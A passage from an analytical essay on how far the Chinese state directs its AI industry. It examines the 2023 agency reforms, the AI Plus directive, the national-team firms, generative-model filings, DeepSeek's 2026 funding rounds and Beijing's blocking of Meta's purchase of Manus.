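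In Zhang's model, how much power leaders have is separate from how often they use it. A highly centralised system can look decentralised during a relaxed phase, so evidence from a single year can mislead. A researcher studying Chinese technology firms would have seen confident entrepreneurs in 2016 but a state in command of the same firms in 2021.

Zhang and her husband, S. Alex Yang, a professor of operations at London Business School, argue that the Chinese state works less like a central planner than like Apple or Nvidia (Yang and Zhang 2026, *China scaling AI like platform company*). The state sets a direction and common standards, runs pilot zones and helps with procurement, then leaves private firms to compete. In *The Platform State*, a Sinica podcast interview, Zhang points out that Uber grew quickly without owning any cars. To set standards for humanoid robots, the Chinese authorities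 have enlisted over 120 organisations, among them firms, industry groups and academic institutions. Individual firms may make little profit, but the country gains cheaper products and stronger supply chains. Platform companies also guard their ecosystems, and Zhang and Yang see the blocked sale of the AI company Manus to Meta as an example of the state doing the same.

The comparison explains how an ambitious state can coexist with fierce private competition, which is hard to explain under the master-strategy reading. It describes the state itself less well, because Apple has one management and can see what happens in its app store, whereas MIIT could not monitor computing power nationwide until September 2026. Sinica also presents excess entry and price wars as part of the design, and the later campaign against them as the state moderating competition it had engineered. If both the excess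 and the correction count as design, it is hard to imagine an outcome that would count against the theory. Yang and Zhang do concede that the approach risks misguided investment and chronic overcapacity.

### What the 2023 reforms changed

Chinese leaders' early thinking about AI drew heavily on 5G, where state-led development had helped Huawei and ZTE advance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that they understood AI mainly through particular uses, such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five days after the CAC and its partners had signed the deep synthesis regulation. The gap with the United States alarmed the leadership, which reconsidered the balance between controlling technology companies and encouraging them.

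Much of the reorganisation came in a package of Party and state reforms in March 2023. The table combines two accounts from 2026, Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* and the RAND report *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* by DiPippo, Sine and Lenain.

| Body | Change from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Central Science and Technology Commission | The Party revived it and placed it above the ministries. Its chair is Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost leadership. |
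| MOST | It became the commission's office and now concentrates on strategy, basic research and reform of the science system. It gave up peripheral work such as agricultural science. |
| MIIT | It took the lead on applied technology and manufacturing. |
| National Data Administration | This new agency under the NDRC promotes the use of data. It took over some of the CAC's powers. |
| NDRC | The leadership asked it to coordinate AI policy across ministries, but never announced this. |

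MOST moved closer to the Party leadership but lost influence over regulation. It had led the early push for compulsory ethics reviews of research in sensitive fields, including AI, but MIIT was in charge by the time the final rules appeared in 2025. People in China have told Sheehan that MOST is now meant to resemble the White House's science policy office. He is unsure how similar they are, because MOST has more say over funding. The first head of the National Data Administration came from the CAC, which he thinks may have been a compromise between the two sides.

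The NDRC's new role may be the most important of these changes and is the hardest to document. Before 2023 the NDRC dealt with AI mainly through computing infrastructure. Sheehan has heard that one of its vice-chairs leads a working group on AI policy across the government, but cannot confirm this. The public evidence is indirect. Since mid-2023 the NDRC has been listed second among the signatories to key regulations.

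Rivalry between agencies continued after the reforms. In 2024 some Chinese AI specialists pressed the government to create an AI safety institute, partly so that China could join an international network of such institutes. Sheehan was told that parts of the bureaucracy competed for control of it. The government eventually chose a looser association of existing organisations, reportedly under the NDRC. The NDRC was evidently not the automatic choice, even though its reach had grown.

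### AI Plus

Xi has also signaled the importance of AI through study sessions on the subject held by the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body. At one in October 2018, he said that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, and at another in April 2025, he stressed self-reliance and practical applications. Officials learn what the leadership values from such sessions and work out the details themselves.

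The AI Plus directive of 26 August 2025 was more specific, at least on paper. The State Council issued it, but the NDRC wrote it and leads its implementation. Its six areas are science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. It calls for AI devices, agents and applications to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70 percent by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese with legal or policy backgrounds, whether these percentages apply to the six areas or to the whole economy. Their answers differed, and most said the text was unclear. Since nobody has defined how to measure the rate, officials can easily declare success.

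The directive relies on the same method of central signals and local responses that Sheehan described in 2018 and now calls "call-and-response". Within weeks, for example, the NDRC and the National Energy Administration responded with an AI Plus policy for energy.

Sheehan doubted that the wider response would match earlier ones, because local governments were short of money and investors had lost trust in the state after the crackdown of 2020–2022. Government revenue had fallen from about 25 percent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 percent in 2025, and private investment in Chinese AI companies had dropped from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. But he noted that rich cities such as Shenzhen can still pay for experiments, and that the directive gives officials political cover to try things that might fail and may encourage judges to favour AI companies in copyright disputes.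 On balance he was sceptical, and thought that if AI did spread quickly, it would be for other reasons, such as an economic recovery or the tenacity of Chinese entrepreneurs.

### A stronger centre and its limits

DiPippo and colleagues make the most detailed case that China has centralised, though they cover industrial policy as a whole, not only AI. They argue that under Xi the balance between ministries and local governments has shifted decisively towards direct control from Beijing in science, finance and data. In 2018 the leadership turned several informal "leading groups" into permanent Party commissions with their own offices, and in 2023 it added commissions for finance and for science and technology. It also strengthened the bodies that audit and discipline local officials.

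Their argument about money may be stronger than the one about institutions. Income from land sales has fallen and Beijing has capped local borrowing, while the central government and the national banks can still raise large sums. Beijing has also moved from local subsidies towards tax breaks and mandates whose terms it sets. Local governments that are short of money have less room for an independent industrial policy, whatever their formal powers. The 15th Five-Year Plan also calls for a "unified national market", meant to stop provinces from protecting their own firms and outbidding one another with subsidies.

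The same report describes centralisation as "far from complete". Local planning commissions and industry departments still answer mainly to local governments, and promotion still depends mostly on economic growth. Local officials even control the reviews meant to stop local protectionism. DiPippo and colleagues find that coordination is strongest when leaders set priorities and weaker when others carry them out. They also cite research suggesting that centralisation under Xi has made officials comply more with central directives but experiment less, at a measurable economic cost. This research is better evidence of control than the creation of a new commission, because it concerns what officials did, but it is not specific to AI.

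Bartley attributes the Party's tighter grip partly to American export controls. He says the older arrangement had worked until then because Chinese developers could still buy what they needed abroad. Drawing partly on work by MERICS, a German think tank, he says local governments could pursue their own interests as long as they respected the centre's red lines. He thinks they have less freedom to do so now.

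Bartley's main example of the old model's failure is semiconductors. China aimed to supply 70 percent of its own needs by 2025, but by 2024 it supplied an estimated 30 percent. However, chips were among the fields Beijing directed most closely, so the missed target is poor evidence against decentralisation and could equally count against central planning. He also writes that early results suggest the new approach is working, but he does not show which results it produced.

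Sheehan is more cautious about how much the reforms have achieved. Writing in 2026, he says it is unclear how the NDRC's coordination works or how effective it is, and he calls parts of his own account of bureaucratic turf wars informed speculation. The NDRC might overrule other ministries, or it might only circulate drafts and collect objections, and its place on a list of signatories would not show which.

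Better evidence would be a case where the NDRC or the new science commission made a powerful ministry or province give up something it wanted. The AI Plus policy for energy doesn't qualify, because the National Energy Administration already answers to the NDRC.

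## What the record of leading firms shows

If Beijing directs Chinese AI under one plan, the companies it picked should be among today's leaders. Between 2017 and 2019, the Ministry of Science and Technology named 15 firms to a "national team" and assigned each a field in which to run an open AI platform. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025), a European Corporate Governance Institute paper, lists all 15.

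| Year | Firms and assigned fields |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Alibaba Cloud (smart cities), Baidu (autonomous vehicles), Tencent (medical imaging), iFlytek (voice) |
| 2018 | SenseTime (intelligent vision) |
| 2019 | Yitu (visual computing), Mininglamp (marketing), Huawei (basic software and hardware), Ping An (financial inclusion), Hikvision (video perception), JD.com (supply chains), Megvii (visual perception), Qihoo 360 (security), TAL Education (education), Xiaomi (home automation) |

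The title made a firm the official leader in its field. Cheng and Lim write that these firms receive state investment, help with regulation and partnerships, but they do not say how much of this came with the title. At least two of the firms had state partners well before MOST chose them. The state-owned carrier China Mobile agreed in 2014 to buy 15 percent of iFlytek and to cooperate with it on voice technology. JD.com, which MOST chose as the leader in supply chains in 2019, had been testing delivery drones across Shaanxi since 2017 with the province's permission. Both cases fit Sheehan's 2018 view that the title mostly recognised existing leaders.

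Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei still matter a great deal in 2026, but the list omits ByteDance, which runs the Doubao chatbot, and four start-ups that now compete with it: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai). *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that DeepSeek was worth about $59 billion and Zhipu $95 billion in June 2026. The comparison is partly unfair because DeepSeek did not exist in 2019. The choice of fields is more revealing, because MOST assigned some form of computer vision to four firms but did not assign general-purpose language models to any.

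The title also did not protect a firm that had bet on the wrong technology or customer. SenseTime has lost money since 2019 and has moved from facial recognition towards generative AI and systems for cars. Its revenue fell by 10.6 percent in 2023, partly because its smart-city projects brought in less money and public customers did not pay their bills.

### Who registers AI models

A list of 15 favoured firms reveals little about the rest of the industry. Since 2023, companies have had to file any generative AI model with regulators before offering it to the public, and these filings provide a much larger sample. In *China's AI Landscape*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Qian analysed more than 6,000 of them up to November 2025.

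Private companies have dominated the filings since 2023, both for models they developed themselves and for services built on other firms' models. State-owned companies have become more active but remain secondary. China Mobile has three models in the registry, China Telecom five and the IT group Inspur seven. Public institutions mostly file narrow tools, such as medical assistants from five public hospitals. The information centre of Guangxi, the region that adapted the national goal to focus on Southeast Asia, built a model for legal cooperation with countries there.

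Five provinces account for over 80 percent of the filings, partly because dozens of cities there pay between RMB 500,000 and 5 million for each one. Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its reward from RMB 2 million to 5 million between 2023 and 2025. Many local governments then cite the number of filings as a measure of innovation, although their own payments helped increase it.

Filings for services using existing models surged about three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and filings for new models surged about six months after the release. Since regulators take two to five months to review a filing, companies seem to have reacted quickly to a competitor's success. However, the government also embraced AI companies in those months, and the registry does not show how much each influence contributed.

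The record has other gaps. DeepSeek's successive models share one entry, so most technical progress since 2023 doesn't show. The record also leaves out military research, tools that companies use internally, and services offered only abroad. Each entry names the company that built a model but not its investors or the officials who may have encouraged it. Qian's subtitle calls the industry "a free-for-all, not a central plan", but the article ultimately describes a "hybrid model" shaped by competition between local governments. The second description is better because every company in the data needed the regulators' acceptance to launch.

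### The state as investor, regulator and buyer

Cheng and Lim examined three ways the state deals with the national team that are missing from the registry. They used company documents, regulations and procurement contracts.

The state usually owns little or none of these firms. Its average stake across the 15 firms was 6.17 percent in December 2024, and its 41.6 percent stake in Hikvision accounts for almost half of that average. Ten firms had no state equity. (One passage in the paper puts the number with state equity at only three, but the paper's table lists five.) Even a small stake can come with a seat on a board committee that discusses strategy. Under its agreement with iFlytek, China Mobile nominates at least one member of the committee on long-term plans, large investments and research priorities. The chairman of a Shenzhen state investment company that owns 5.29 percent of Ping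 An sits on a similar committee there.

The "special management shares" that Ding described, now often called golden shares, can be more powerful. A state body with around 1 percent of a company can gain a veto over decisions such as investments and senior appointments. A fund controlled by the CAC has bought small stakes of this kind in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. The state also has personal ties to company leaders, even where it owns no shares. The heads of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com have all held seats in the national legislature or its advisory body. Executives can also use these seats to influence the state, and Baidu's Robin Li has used his to argue for rules that favour self-driving cars.

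Local governments often let companies start before national rules exist. In Wuhan and Shenzhen, the city and a company moved first, and central officials followed. Wuhan allowed Baidu to run driverless taxis in 2022, though China had no national law on who was liable for a crash, and by 2024 Baidu had more than 400 of them there. Meituan began commercial drone deliveries in Shenzhen in 2021 and received formal approval from the national aviation regulator only in 2023.

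The third role is buyer. Other researchers, including Beraja and colleagues in earlier work, have argued that police contracts help Chinese AI firms by giving them access to surveillance data. Cheng and Lim found contracts that forbid companies from keeping this data. Yitu had to give a railway police bureau the source code of a facial recognition system, keep no copies and delete the police's data. Huawei faces a penalty of 30 percent of the contract's value if it breaks similar rules in its cloud contract with Sichuan's government. But these are only two contracts, a written ban does not prove that companies obey it, and Cheng and Lim do not rule out informal sharing.

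Cheng and Lim conclude that the relationship between the state and firms is collaborative and "not necessarily autocratic". The evidence on investment supports a narrower claim, that some firms have state-appointed directors. Cheng and Lim describe no decision that one of these directors changed. They also suggest that companies adjust to political expectations without being told to. This is plausible but very hard to test, because a company that anticipates an order behaves just like one that wanted to do the same thing anyway.

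### DeepSeek: from a hedge fund to state investors

DeepSeek had no such ties at first. It began in 2023 as the AI unit of High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by Liang Wenfeng, and took no outside capital for three years. *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, says that when R1 became a worldwide sensation in early 2025, many people in the Chinese industry credited this independence, because no investor was pressing the company to make money quickly.

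R1 was close to ideal evidence for the fragmented reading, because a company outside the national team, with no money from a guidance fund, had produced the country's most admired model. Supporters of the master-strategy reading pointed to what the state could gain from it. Two House committee chairmen called the spread of Chinese open-weight models, the kind that made DeepSeek famous, a deliberate strategy. People close to Liang say he releases models openly because he believes everyone should benefit from the technology. Both accounts can be true, since officials can promote a practice they did not invent.

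Officials noticed DeepSeek early. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a meeting with experts and business leaders on 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out, and in February Liang attended Xi's meeting with private entrepreneurs. Such invitations bring both protection and obligations, though outsiders don't know what officials asked of him.

In June 2026, DeepSeek raised money from outsiders for the first time. Liang himself put in about RMB 20 billion of the more than 50 billion raised, although some observers had expected the state's main semiconductor fund to lead the round. Tencent contributed 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. According to 陈's account, which rests on unnamed sources, these investors had to pay into a partnership that Liang manages, give up voting rights and keep their shares for five years. The one exception was the national AI fund, which invested RMB 1 billion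 directly in DeepSeek, with voting rights and no lock-up.

Company records confirm the direct stake. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) gives the fund's registered share as 0.28 percent and DeepSeek's value as RMB 320 to 350 billion, which makes the stake worth roughly RMB 0.9 to 1 billion. The evidence for the voting rights still comes from the anonymous sources. If they are right, the state obtained terms that Tencent could not get with ten times the money. But 0.28 percent of the votes cannot decide anything by itself. Golden shares matter because they carry a veto, and none of the reports on the deal mentions one.

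DeepSeek's second round, in October, raised RMB 105.5 billion. State-owned investors supplied about 27 percent of it, up from 2 percent in June, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. They included China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, and the national AI fund added another RMB 1 billion. By 17 November the fund's registered share had risen to 0.39 percent, according to 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026).

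Liang kept control of DeepSeek. The new investors put their money into a second partnership and received no votes, according to 郭's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026). A company 99 percent owned by Liang runs the partnership. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) cites an estimate of 67.42 percent for his combined direct and indirect holdings.

During DeepSeek's funding negotiations, one state investor stayed out because its own rules did not allow it to join through the deal's structure, and investors who asked for better terms were told there was nothing to discuss. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) attributes both details to unnamed people familiar with the deal. If they are accurate, DeepSeek made large state-owned companies accept its conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the state directs the firm by investing in it.

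Liang's stated aim also differs from the government's. According to Jiang's source, he told investors in May that DeepSeek wanted only to make its models more intelligent, whereas the AI Plus programme mainly aims to spread AI applications. But DeepSeek needs so much money that it may have to raise more, and the state investors that supplied over a quarter of the last round could bargain harder next time.

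### Pressure over chips

DeepSeek needs the money largely for chips. The Information's sources said that the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about RMB 15 million to 19 million during the four months of DeepSeek's second fundraising, and that this was one reason the company doubled its target.

Chinese officials have pressed companies to buy from domestic suppliers. In July 2025 the CAC publicly summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. The *Financial Times*, citing anonymous sources, reported in August that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips after it released R1, and that technical problems forced it to go back to Nvidia's for training. In September the newspaper reported, also from anonymous sources, that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip.

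These reports describe officials interfering in a basic technical choice of the kind the 2017 plan had left to companies. If the account of DeepSeek is correct, it also suggests that this pressure had limits. Officials could ask DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, but the chips were not good enough to train the model, and more than a year later DeepSeek was still planning around the price of Nvidia's chips.

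### Manus and the power to block

The clearest use of state power against an AI company was against Manus, which had tried to leave China. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research or building an app. Its founders started the business in Beijing and moved it to Singapore in July 2025. That December, Meta announced it was buying Manus, reportedly for around $2 billion. Meta promised that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would close its operations in China.

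Chinese officials said in January that they would investigate Meta's acquisition of Manus. In March they barred Manus's two co-founders from leaving the country, according to the *Financial Times*. On 27 April the NDRC prohibited the acquisition in a one-line statement and told the parties to withdraw. It gave no reasons and did not name Meta (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, Associated Press). The decision came from an office that reviews foreign investment for security risks. Meta replied that the deal had complied fully with the law.

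It was unclear how anyone could undo the sale. Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, explained that Manus's staff had already joined Meta and that earlier backers, including Tencent, had received their money. Gordon doubts that Manus was especially strategic and thinks Beijing may have been reacting to the company's very visible attempt to stop being Chinese. An industry analyst quoted by the Associated Press took the opposite view, that China regards AI talent as a core security asset. The NDRC has not given its reasons, so both explanations remain possible.

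Manus is strong evidence against judging a company's independence by its origins. It was private and had moved its headquarters abroad, but Beijing still had power over the company and its founders. Similarly, DeepSeek's hedge-fund money explains how it could build R1 without the state, but not whether it could refuse a government order today.

The case is much weaker evidence of planning. Officials let Manus move to Singapore and announced their investigation only after Meta had announced the purchase. A government working from a detailed plan for its AI companies would probably have acted before the staff and the money had moved. The order also doesn't specify what Manus should build or who should pay for it. It could even have an effect Beijing dislikes, since Gordon expects that some founders may now set up abroad from the beginning.

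A veto becomes more like planning when companies must ask permission in advance. Just before the Manus order, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was considering a rule requiring AI companies to get approval before taking American investment, and that Moonshot and ByteDance had already received warnings. A formal rule would let officials decide which foreign money reaches which company, and might make start-ups more dependent on domestic investors, many of them state-owned. However, US rules already bar most American investment in Chinese AI.

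DeepSeek and Manus are also a poor sample of Chinese AI companies. Both became famous for doing something extraordinary, and few founders can put RMB 20 billion into their own company or turn away investors who want a vote. Most of the thousands of AI firms that government funds have backed never make the news, and a local fund manager may have far more say over one of them than the national AI fund has over DeepSeek.
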